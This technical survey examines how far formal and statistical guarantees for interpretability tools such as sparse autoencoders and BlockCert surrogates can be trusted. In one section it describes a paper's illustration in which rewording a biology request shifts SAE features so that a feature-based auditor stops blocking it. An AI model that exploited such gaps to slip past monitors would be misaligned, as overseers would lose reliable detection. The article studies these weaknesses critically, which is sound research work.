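One way to bound the error is to build a difference network, which feeds the same activation to the original part of the model and its replacement, then subtracts the results. Suppose the original computes 2*x*, the replacement computes 1.9*x*, and *x* lies between 1 and 3. Bounded separately, the outputs lie in [2, 6] and [1.9, 5.7], so the difference could be as large as 4.1. The difference network computes 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.3. In a real network the two parts are not linear, so the verifier represents each as a linear function plus a range of possible approximation error, and subtracts the linear functions before it computes the bound.

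The hidden layer of GPT-2's SAE has 24,576 features, so verifying it could take a lot of time and memory. But the SAE's only nonlinear step is between a linear encoder and a linear decoder. Once the verifier has a linear approximation for each feature, it can combine the whole SAE into one 768-by-768 matrix plus an error range. This reduces the time and memory needed for the SAE about 32-fold. The median check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

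Finding the smallest valid *δ* exactly is usually infeasible, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from both sides. An attack searches *H* for an activation with a large error, which gives a lower bound on *δ*, and the verifier proves an upper bound. If the attack finds an error of 2 and the verifier proves that no error exceeds 5, the smallest valid *δ* lies between 2 and 5. For feature overlap, the attack gives an upper bound on the minimum overlap, and the verifier proves a lower bound.

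Ladner and Althoff certified a typical *δ* below 1 for the SAE at GPT-2's layer 1. Both bounds rise in later layers, so a loose verifier alone does not explain the trend. They consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully.

A bound on *δ* does not limit the effect on the model's output, because later layers can amplify an error. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures that effect by putting the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and computing the loss on held-out text. Adding allowances for the change in loss, missing features and sampling error gives a limit on the original model's average loss that holds with high probability for text from the same source. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, which is the opposite of Ladner and Althoff's trend. Both trends can be right, because Ladner and Althoff bound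 the worst error in any coordinate, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound an average over ordinary text, and an error in a late layer has fewer layers left to amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. An SAE could considerably damage the model's predictions and still meet this standard.

### Verification-aware training

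Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an extra penalty on the size of the set of errors that the verifier could not rule out. The certified bound on *δ* fell by about 90%. The retrained SAE was also sparser, averaging 13.9 active features on ordinary text instead of 74.4.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the remaining bound is still high. In one set of results for the retrained SAE, the median certified *δ* was 50.5, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 872. For the median test sentence, the radius of the box was only 0.69, so no coordinate could move further than that from the centre. (Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but this is the same roughly tenfold improvement multiplied over 768 dimensions.)

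They also tested boxes of fixed sizes. The table gives the median certified *δ*.

| Largest change to any coordinate | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, retraining makes the bound almost three times worse. The retrained SAE's bound changes little between the two smallest boxes, which suggests that much of the remaining error is present on unmodified text. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that retraining makes reconstruction of the original sentences slightly worse, and attribute this to a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

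### Features that provably stay in the top 20

The verifier's calculations can also show that a particular feature stays in the top 20 throughout the box. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values each feature can take there, and a feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value.

Suppose instead that the list holds the top two features, with A between 5 and 7, B between 3 and 6, and C between 1 and 4. On the original sentence, the top two are A and B. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A is certain to stay on the list. But both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out.

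Even with the retrained SAEs, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features pass this test, which guarantees a Jaccard index of about 0.05 to 0.08. The others do not necessarily change, because the test considers each feature's range separately, and there may be no activation that both minimises B and maximises C. Ladner and Althoff think the model is a likely cause of the low figure, since minor paraphrases change its predicted next token 21% of the time. If the model processes two paraphrases differently, a faithful SAE should show different features. Their results do not separate this effect from the looseness of the test.

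### What Lean checked and what it did not

Ladner and Althoff's verifier is CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. They added several steps to it, including the one that combines the SAE into a single matrix, and had to show that these steps never lose a possible value. They wrote proofs of this in Lean 4 with the help of AI tools, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs.

One of the added steps subtracts the replacement network's range from the MLP's. For a single coordinate, it amounts to this:

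```lean
theorem gap_upper (mlp rep a b : ℝ)
    (h1 : mlp ≤ a) (h2 : b ≤ rep) :
    mlp - rep ≤ a - b := by linarith
```

If the MLP's output is at most `a` and the replacement's output is at least `b`, their difference is at most `a - b`. CORA computes `a`. If a bug makes CORA return 4 when the MLP can reach 6, then `h1`, the assumption that the MLP's output is at most `a`, is false for some activations, and the reported *δ* may be too small.

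The soundness argument assumes that CORA's own bounds are sound, and Lean checks that the added steps preserve soundness. Users also have to trust that the MATLAB program carries out the steps in the theorem, that the Python code exported the right weights, and that rounding errors do not matter. Ladner and Althoff used unit tests to check their AI-assisted code, which can catch mistakes but do not prove that the code matches the theorem.

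Lean made the algebra in these results more reliable, but the algebra was probably not the weakest part of the argument. The steps that subtract ranges and combine matrices are short enough for a careful reader to check by hand. CORA is a much larger program, and VNN-COMP has shown that verifiers sometimes return wrong answers. A checker for CORA's results, like the one for Marabou, would reduce the need for trust more than the Lean proofs do.

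### Boxes drawn around samples

To give a guarantee for every paraphrase of a sentence, a verifier would start with a set containing all of them, such as every combination of synonyms, and propagate that set through the model to the layer with the SAE. CORA can enclose the effect of each attention layer and MLP, but the enclosures often become too loose to be useful.

So Ladner and Althoff build the set at each layer from samples. They run the paraphrases through the model, record the activations at the target word, and take the range of each coordinate. Like the boxes in VNN-COMP's sentence-classifier benchmark, the resulting boxes can include points that no sentence produces and leave out the activations of paraphrases that nobody tried. For example, if two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box contains (1, 0) but not (2, 2).

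They propose to close this gap by chaining the layers. For each block, the verifier would show that every output lies inside the next block's input box. If the first box contained every synonym combination, the guarantees would then extend through the whole model. This does not work yet because the sampled boxes are too small to contain the outputs. For GPT-2's layer 6, the box would have to be about five times as wide.

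Widening the boxes makes the bounds much weaker. In the test with fixed sizes, increasing the box size from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained SAE's median *δ* from 94.6 to 18,102. Ladner and Althoff also suggest giving the verifier more time or retraining the language model itself, but they leave the full chain to future work.

### "Culture a sample"

To show why this matters for safety, the paper opens with an auditor who uses SAE features to decide whether to block the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" have biology-related labels, such as "cellular processes & molecular biology" and "mold growth and health implications", so the auditor blocks the request. In the paper's illustration, a synonym then shifts the features to a workplace sense of "culture",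 and the request passes.

In the experiment behind the illustration, Ladner and Althoff made a box in activation space from one-word changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched it for an activation that suppressed the four biology features. They found one where all four had dropped out of the top eight. That activation need not correspond to any real sentence, so the experiment does not show that writing "somebody" would get the request past an auditor.

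The example also depends on the feature labels, which no bound in the paper covers. They come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of AI-written descriptions. On the original sentence, the top eight features also include ones labelled "copyright / licensing" and "cultural practices". The second may respond to the word "culture" in the wrong sense, or its label may be wrong.

The verifier identifies the feature labelled "cellular processes & molecular biology" only by its number, 11863. Relabelling it "football" would not change any certified *δ* or overlap. A proof that this feature stays in the top eight would show that it is still active, but researchers would need experiments on text to test whether it responds to cell biology. Retraining the SAE for tighter bounds can change what its features respond to, so researchers would have to test the labels again.

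A faithful SAE can also miss a concept. Ladner and Althoff point out that a dictionary with too few features may have no feature that represents some unsafe concept. An auditor who reads only the active features would then see no warning, even if all the labels were correct.

A plausible label also does not show that the model has learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions. It warns that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. A verifier could also issue an equally valid certificate for a value of *δ* for an SAE on one of those networks.

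## A Lean theorem fed with measured errors: BlockCert

Ladner and Althoff bounded the error of a replacement network at one layer, but not that error's effect on the model's output. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses a theorem checked in Lean to combine the errors of all the layers into one bound for the whole language model. Andric measures these errors by running the model on a few short prompts.

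### What a certificate records

BlockCert divides a transformer into blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP. For each block it builds a surrogate, a stand-in that a short Python program can run from stored weights. It then gives the block and its surrogate the same recorded activations and measures the distance between their outputs at every token. The certificate lists the largest and the average error, along with three coverage figures:

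- *Activation coverage* is the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01.
- *Path coverage* is the share of tokens for which attention masks and other yes-or-no choices match.
- *Loss coverage* is the share of the model's total loss that comes from tokens whose own loss hardly changes when the surrogate replaces the block.

A block usually passes if its activation coverage is at least 0.94 and its loss coverage at least 0.9. Up to 6% of tokens can therefore have an activation error of any size.

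A BlockCert certificate contains measurements and digital fingerprints (hashes) of the files behind them, and a script can repeat the measurements to confirm them. Andric calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and distinguishes them from formal proofs, which they do not contain, unlike robustness certificates.

In all the experiments, the surrogate is a copy of the original block with the same weights, so any error comes from numerical differences between two programs doing the same calculation. Such a surrogate explains no more than the block it replaces, and Andric acknowledges that someone still has to work out what the weights mean. The experiments are better seen as a trial run of the error accounting that a simpler, more interpretable surrogate would need.

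### The composition theorem

Let *B*₀, *B*₁ and so on be the original blocks and *S*₀, *S*₁ and so on their surrogates. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- For every input *x*, the outputs *Sᵢ*(*x*) and *Bᵢ*(*x*) are at most *εᵢ* apart.
- Both *Bᵢ* and *Sᵢ* have Lipschitz constant *Lᵢ*, so moving the input of either by some distance moves its output by at most *Lᵢ* times that distance.

The theorem bounds the difference between the two models' final outputs by the sum of the *εᵢ*, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the blocks after it.

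With two blocks, the proof goes as follows. After the first block, the original model has the activation *y* = *B*₀(*x*) and the surrogate model has *y′* = *S*₀(*x*). These are at most *ε*₀ apart. The second step compares *S*₁(*y′*) with *B*₁(*y*), which differ in both the function and the input, so the proof goes through *S*₁(*y*):

- *S*₁(*y′*) and *S*₁(*y*) are at most *L*₁*ε*₀ apart, by the Lipschitz assumption.
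- *S*₁(*y*) and *B*₁(*y*) are at most *ε*₁ apart, by the error assumption.

The total error is at most *L*₁*ε*₀ + *ε*₁. With a third block, the bound becomes *L*₂(*L*₁*ε*₀ + *ε*₁) + *ε*₂, and further blocks follow the same pattern.

The bound depends far more on the Lipschitz constants than on the errors. TinyLlama, the main model in the experiments, has 22 blocks. If each has an error of 0.01, the theorem gives these totals:

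| Every Lipschitz constant equals | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 150 |
| 2 | 42,000 |

At 1.5, the first block's error alone contributes about 50, because 21 later blocks can amplify it.

### Tests on three language models

| Model | Blocks | Prompts | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Block 0 and a sweep of others | 2 in the main test | Almost exactly 1 |
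| TinyLlama-1.1B | All 22 | 4 ordinary prompts (90 tokens) and 10 stress prompts (251 tokens) | About 0.945 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0, 5 and 10 | The same as for TinyLlama | Above the 0.94 threshold |

The average error was about 0.0000002 for GPT-2 and ranged from about 0.002 to 0.04 for the five TinyLlama blocks with published figures. Andric reports total errors of around 0.01 for Llama-3.2-3B. The stress prompts include legal contracts, poetry, code and text in several languages.

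Andric also assembled a complete TinyLlama from surrogates and compared its perplexity with the original's. A perplexity of 253 means that a model's next-token predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 253 equally likely tokens. Both models scored about 253.1618 on the stress prompts, differing by about 0.00006. This is good evidence that the Python program applies the weights and masks correctly, but the match is expected because the two models have identical weights. Perplexity is also an average, so a higher loss on one token can offset a lower loss on another.

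### The largest measured error and the largest possible error

In Lean, the error assumption for one block can be written like this:

```lean
(h : ∀ x, ‖S x - B x‖ ≤ ε)
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every". A measurement on 251 tokens gives the largest error among those tokens, but a longer prompt or a different language could produce a larger one.

Some of the published errors understate the worst case even on the tokens that Andric tested. The paper's summary table gives 0.0066 as the worst error for block 5, but this matches the average error reported elsewhere in the paper. The block's activation coverage is about 0.95, so around 5% of its tokens have errors above 0.01. For block 15, the table gives 0.024, which also matches an average. If 95.5% of tokens have errors of at most 0.01 and the average is 0.024, the remaining tokens must average at least 0.3, so the true maximum is more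 than ten times the number in the table. Using 0.024 as *ε*₁₅ in the theorem would make the hypothesis false on the same prompts that produced the number, but Lean would still accept the proof.

Correcting the maximum would not settle what happens on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits which matched a network on sample images often failed on images very close to them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that ruling out such failures by testing alone can require impractically many tests. Suppose a network reads a string of bits, and 40 positions in the string are chosen. For each of the 2⁴⁰ patterns those positions can hold, there is a slightly larger network that gives wrong answers only on inputs with that pattern. Each test input contains one pattern, so it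 can expose at most one of these faulty networks, and ruling them all out takes about a trillion tests. For the transformers in the theorem, "slightly larger" means one more attention head and six more numbers per token in the residual stream.

This is a worst case for a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. BlockCert's surrogates have the same weights as the original blocks, which makes a hidden fault of this kind implausible. A surrogate trained to imitate a block could more plausibly have one. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, and some that passed extensive checks still made mistakes on a large new test set.

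The theorem assumes more than its proof uses. At each step, the proof compares *Sᵢ* with *Bᵢ* only at the activation the original model produces. One could therefore replace "for every *x*" with "for every activation the original model produces on these prompts", and correctly recorded maxima would satisfy the assumption. But on those prompts, one can measure the final difference directly by running both models. Andric did so for TinyLlama and found a maximum difference of about 2.13 across all layers and tokens.

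That measurement is a useful check on the theorem's inputs. The largest error in the summary table is 0.041. If all 22 blocks had that error and every Lipschitz constant were 1, the total could not exceed 0.90. So either some errors are larger than the table suggests or some Lipschitz constants are above 1. (The table covers only five blocks, so a much larger error elsewhere is possible.)

### Where the Lipschitz constants come from

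Andric states that nobody can currently prove a constant of 1 for every block of a real transformer, and treats the Lipschitz property as a modelling assumption. Another of Andric's experiments suggests that 1 is too low. Andric scaled the MLP output in block 15 of TinyLlama to a third of its size to see whether the model would refuse harmful requests more often. This changed the block's output by about 4.26 and the final activations by up to 42.23, roughly a tenfold amplification. Six blocks follow block 15, so their constants must average at least 1.47. In the table of totals, the row for 1.5 is therefore more realistic than the row for 1, though even 1.5 may be too low.

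The theorem requires an upper limit on how much each block can amplify an error, and Andric calculated one for five blocks. For attention, the constants range from about 100 to 570 and come from the weight matrices' spectral norms (the most each matrix can stretch a vector). For the MLPs, the bound propagation tool auto-LiRPA gave constants between 1,100 and 1,900. Combining the two gives a constant between 160,000 and 600,000 per block. If all 22 blocks had a constant of 160,000, the first block's error of 0.002 would by itself add more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound. Andric acknowledges that the bound is many orders of magnitude larger than the measured error.

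The bound is loose, and there are also reasons to doubt that it is valid. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An example with three tokens shows why. The tokens are the numbers 0, *s* and −*s*, and the output for the first token is a weighted average of all three, where each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first token. When the first token is 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first token increases by a tiny amount *t*, the weights shift towards *s* and the output moves by about *t*(2*s*² + 1)/3. The output therefore moves about 67 times as far as the input if *s* is 10, and 6,667 times as far if *s* is 100.

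Real transformers normalise activations before attention, which limits their length to some number *R*. For this case, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of one head in a model like TinyLlama is at most

√3 · ‖*V*‖ · √(‖*A*‖²*R*⁴(*n* + 1) + *n*),

where *n* is the number of tokens, *A* combines the query and key matrices, *V* is the value matrix, and the double bars denote spectral norms. With ‖*V*‖ = 1 and ‖*A*‖*R*² = 100, the formula gives about 1,050 for 36 tokens and 5,500 for 1,000 tokens. Castin and colleagues also have a bound that holds at any length, but for the same values it is about 10⁸⁹. An attention constant of useful size therefore needs a stated limit on the length of the prompt, and Andric's table gives none.

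Measuring attention on ordinary text can underestimate its worst-case sensitivity. When Castin and colleagues ran the language model BERT on text, the sensitivity of its attention grew roughly with the fourth root of the prompt length. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew with the square root, as fast as the formula allows.

The MLP constants hold only within a ball of radius 1, but the activations of the two TinyLlama models differ by up to 2.13, so the surrogate's activation can fall outside a ball centered on the original's. Distances must also be measured the same way. Andric records the error at each token separately, whereas Castin and colleagues treat the whole prompt as one long vector. For a 36-token prompt, the error of that vector can be six times the largest error at any single token.

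Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, use the same formula to study errors caused by compressing a model's weights. Lean checked the two-layer case. They replace each layer's Lipschitz constant with the ratio of its output size to its input size, and warn that this ratio is not a true Lipschitz constant. The two can be very different. For example, if a layer maps 10 to 10 and 10.1 to 12, the ratios are 1 and about 1.19, but the layer turns a difference of 0.1 into a difference of 2, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 20. With their measured ratios, the formula gives total errors of up to about 17, which they present as a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

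### A sound bound over a stated region

One way to repair the error assumption is to choose a region of activations and prove a bound on the error throughout that region, as Ladner and Althoff did for SAEs and transcoders. This should be easier for BlockCert because it copies the weights, which leaves only rounding error to bound. Murray's method bounds rounding error for simpler networks but does not yet cover transformers.

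The Lipschitz constants are harder to repair, because multiplying them usually gives too large a bound, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

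Developers could instead train a model to have small constants, but so far this has made models much less accurate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters. With a whole-model bound below 10, their model predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. No activation in that model exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so its behaviour on real text was far from the worst case that the bound allows.

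A more promising approach is to bound how far the output can move within a small region of inputs, without assuming one constant for all inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local Lipschitz bound that accounts for how an attention head spreads its weight. This bound was tighter than earlier ones on a large image model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the output of a single head directly. As the region shrinks, the overestimate falls with the square of the region's radius. The bound was tighter than linear bound propagation on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

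Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the attending token can vary along with the others. A bound for one head must still be extended through the rest of the model. At each block, the region must contain the activations of both the original model and the surrogate, so it has to grow as their difference grows. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carries regions through several transformer blocks to certify claims such as which tokens receive the most attention. Extending such bounds through all 22 blocks of TinyLlama would run into the problem that stopped Ladner and Althoff, whose regions became too large to give useful results.

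### A statistical bound over a stated distribution

The other way to repair the error assumption is to claim that it holds for most inputs instead of all of them. The researcher first defines a distribution of prompts, such as random passages from a certain collection, and draws 299 of them independently. A prompt passes if every block stays within its error limit *εᵢ*. If more than 1% of the distribution failed, all 299 prompts would pass less than 5% of the time. So if they all pass, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the limits hold for at least 99% of prompts. At the same confidence, ten passes would allow failures on up to 26% of prompts. Andric's ten stress prompts do not support even that weaker claim, because Andric designed them by hand instead of drawing them at random.

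Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops bounds of this kind for interpretability experiments. They apply to the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a prompt's tokens that a surrogate reproduces closely. With confidence 1 − *δ*, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the measured one. At 95% confidence, ten random prompts give a margin of 0.43. An average coverage of 0.955 would then be compatible with a true average as low as 0.53. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,500 prompts.

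This formula assumes that the researcher fixes *n* in advance. Someone who checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good has many chances to get a good result by luck. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler version.

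Andric's theorem can use either kind of statistical premise, because its proof works for one prompt at a time. If the error limits hold on 99% of prompts, the bound on the final error holds on those prompts too. If the inputs are average errors, the same sum bounds the average final error. The published TinyLlama figures appear to be averages, so they would suit the second version. Lean could check the step from the sample to the interval, but it could not check whether the people who collected the data drew the prompts independently from the stated distribution.

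Both versions still need valid Lipschitz constants. A simpler method, which doesn't need them, is to run the original and surrogate models on the same random prompts and apply the statistics directly to the difference in their final outputs. The composition theorem becomes more useful when someone replaces one surrogate and wants to keep the results for the other 21 blocks. Those results remain valid because each block's error depends only on its own surrogate and the original model's activations.

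## A theorem about sparse autoencoders that Lean helped to correct

A BlockCert surrogate copies the block's weights, so everyone who builds one for a given block gets the same surrogate. An SAE learns its features from a random starting point, so two training runs on the same activations can end with different features. If a feature for French text appears in one run but not another, it may reflect the run more than the language model.

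Nelson and colleagues proved that two runs must nearly agree if certain conditions hold. After the machine learning conference ICML accepted their paper in 2026, they formalised the proof in Lean with AI assistance and found that one of the conditions was too weak. They published a corrected version in November 2026.

### Two runs, two sets of features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

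An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 7 in one run may correspond to feature 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore searched for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

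Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared features had good labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to letters inside longer words. A label can therefore pass a test on text even though a second run would not have produced the feature.

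Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima. Training improves the SAE step by step from its starting point, and different starting points lead to different optima.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less worrying picture. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the features which recur in nearly every run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Features that recur in almost no other run respond mostly to punctuation and fragments of words. These unstable features still span nearly the same subspace in each run, much as two maps can cover the same field with differently oriented axes. But most interpretability claims are about single features, and a claim about a single unstable feature may not carry over to another run.

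More training data helps, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's at both points.

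### What it means for two SAEs to agree

Let SAE A have dictionary *D* and produce the code *z* for some input, and let SAE B have dictionary *D′* and produce *z′*. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data always satisfy

‖*D* − *D′*Π‖ ≤ *ε*_D and ‖*z* − Π*z′*‖ ≤ *ε*_z for almost every input,

where Π reorders the features and may flip their signs. The flips are necessary because some SAEs allow negative values in the code, and a feature with the value 2 contributes the same as its opposite with the value −2. The same Π must work for every input, so nobody can rematch the features sentence by sentence.

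Read literally, this definition requires only that some *ε*_D and *ε*_z exist, and if the codes are bounded, large enough values always satisfy it. A theorem is therefore more informative the smaller it can make these values. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, and Nelson and colleagues call it a "bare minimum".

The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which features are active. Take four features in a plane:

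(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first feature plus 3 times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they share no active feature.

Nelson and colleagues generalise this example into an impossibility theorem, which Lean also checked. They construct a dictionary for which any encoder has an alternative that is equally accurate and sparse but activates different features on some inputs. They go further in the abstract, claiming that different training runs are "likely" to produce different dictionaries and codes, which the theorem doesn't establish. The dictionary it uses is deliberately bad, because all its features lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace, where *k* is the number of active features per input. With *k* = 40 and 768-dimensional activations,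 such an SAE could not represent most of the activation space. The evidence for "likely" comes from experiments like Paulo and Belrose's.

To rule out bad dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues adapt a classical condition, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

for some *δ* below 1. If *δ* is 0, the features involved are all at right angles. Suppose two codes *z*₁ and *z*₂ give the same reconstruction. Then *D*(*z*₁ − *z*₂) = 0, so the left-hand inequality gives (1 − *δ*)‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖² ≤ 0, and the codes must be equal. Their difference can involve any feature that is active in either code, so the condition has to hold for the two sets of active features combined. It fails in the example above, where the combined set has four features in a plane.

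Their approximate version (aRIP) applies the condition only to unions of two active sets that occur in the data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that the classical condition settles only whether one can recover the code when the dictionary is known. Recovering the dictionary is a separate problem, and Nelson and colleagues' main theorem covers both problems.

### The identifiability theorem

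The theorem compares two SAEs that each use *k* features per input. Its main conditions are:

- *Geometry.* Both dictionaries satisfy aRIP with the same *δ*.
- *Richness.* For every feature, the data contain two active sets that have only that feature in common.
- *Accuracy.* Both SAEs rebuild almost every input with an error of length at most *ε*, and *ε* is below a certain limit.
- *Diversity.* Inputs with the same active set vary in all *k* directions. A number *ζ* measures how much.
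- *Boundedness.* No input is longer than *B*.

The conclusion is that every feature of SAE A has a partner in SAE B at a distance of at most 2*ρ*, after a sign flip if necessary, where

*ρ* = (1 + 2/*α*) · 2√*k* *ε* / (*ζ*√(1 − *δ*)) and *α* = √(1 − (2*δ*/(1 + *δ*))²).

The codes differ by at most

2*ε*/√(1 − *δ*) + 2√*k* *ρ*(*B* + *ε*)/(1 − *δ*).

If the other quantities stay fixed, both bounds shrink to zero with *ε*.

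Suppose two features are active at a time. Inputs that activate "French" and "law" lie near the plane containing those two directions, and inputs that activate "French" and "sport" lie near another plane. The two planes cross along the French direction. The proof first shows that SAE B must have nearly the same planes as SAE A, because both reconstruct the same inputs accurately. If the planes nearly match, so do the lines where they cross, and the richness condition guarantees that every feature has a pair of planes that cross along its direction. Once the features match, the geometry condition forces the codes to match too.

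Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about agreement, but theirs assumes much more. It states that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of its assumptions are that training finds the best possible SAE and that all the best possible SAEs have the same features. Given these assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines. Nelson and colleagues derive agreement from conditions on error and geometry, so there is more for a proof assistant to check.

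### The gap in the diversity condition

The original diversity condition required each active set of SAE A to have *k* inputs whose codes point in sufficiently different directions. With two active features, two such inputs determine a plane. If SAE B also uses a single active set for both inputs, its plane must pass close to both points and therefore be close to SAE A's plane.

But SAE B might use one active set for the first input and another for the second. The original proof was meant to rule this out by contradiction, on the grounds that both of B's planes would then be close to A's plane, and so to each other, which the geometry condition forbids. However, showing that one of B's planes is close to A's takes two points, and here each of B's planes has only one.

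A small example shows how the step fails. Suppose every activation is a multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0) or (1, −1, 0, 0). SAE A uses the features (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) for all of them. SAE B has these four features, where 0.71 stands for √½:

| Features of SAE B | Their sum |
|---|---|
| (½, ½, 0.71, 0) and (½, ½, −0.71, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| (½, −½, 0, 0.71) and (½, −½, 0, −0.71) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

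Both SAEs rebuild every activation perfectly with two active features. In each dictionary the features are at right angles, so *δ* is 0. The original diversity condition holds, because SAE A's codes point in two different directions. Yet each of B's features is 60 degrees away from both of A's, ignoring signs. (The example breaks this step and not the whole theorem, because it doesn't satisfy the richness condition.)

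One repair would be to assume that the *k* diverse inputs also share an active set in SAE B. Nelson and colleagues found this unappealing, because it is an assumption about a pair of SAEs instead of a single one. They chose to require that the codes fill a region with positive volume. For each active set *S* there must be a region *G* and a constant *c* > 0 such that

P(*z* ∈ *R* | *S*) ≥ *c* · vol(*R*) for every part *R* of *G*.

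In the example, the codes lie on two lines, which have no area, so the new condition fails. When the condition holds, at least one of SAE B's active sets must cover a part of the region with positive volume, because there are only finitely many of them. That part contains *k* codes in different directions, all with the same active set in SAE B.

Nelson and colleagues argue informally that the new condition is mild. For a given active set, the encoder is a linear function plus a constant, so the spread of the codes comes from the spread of the activations. The condition then fails only if the data have fewer than *k* dimensions in that region, or line up with directions that don't affect the encoder's output.

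However, no language model literally satisfies this condition. A prompt is a finite string of tokens, so a model can produce only countably many different activations, and a countable set has zero volume. The condition treats activations as if they filled a continuous region, which may be a harmless idealisation, but Lean cannot check whether it is.

### The part of the repair that is still on paper

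The Lean version of the theorem starts from a ball of possible codes for each of SAE A's active sets. At every code in the ball, SAE B's active sets receive weights that add up to 1. These weights play the role of probabilities, because this version contains no probability distribution. Where a weight is positive, there must be an observation that both SAEs reconstruct to within *ε*. The theorem also assumes that any large enough part of the ball contains a diverse batch of codes. If SAE B has three candidate active sets, for example, "large enough" means at least a third of the ball's volume.

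From these hypotheses, Lean checks that some diverse batch shares an active set in SAE B, then checks the rest of the argument up to the explicit bounds. Nelson and colleagues state that they did not formalise the step from the new diversity condition to the Lean hypotheses. That step is a volume argument on paper, and the original error was in this part of the proof. A reader who wants to rely on the theorem as the paper states it therefore still has to check that step by hand.

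Formalising the proof also strengthened the theorem by showing that two assumptions were unnecessary. One was part of the richness condition, and the other required each code to be the best possible one for its active set.

The SAE in the theorem is slightly different from the ones in the experiments, which add a learned constant to *Dz*. Two runs can learn different constants, and the theorem doesn't account for that difference.

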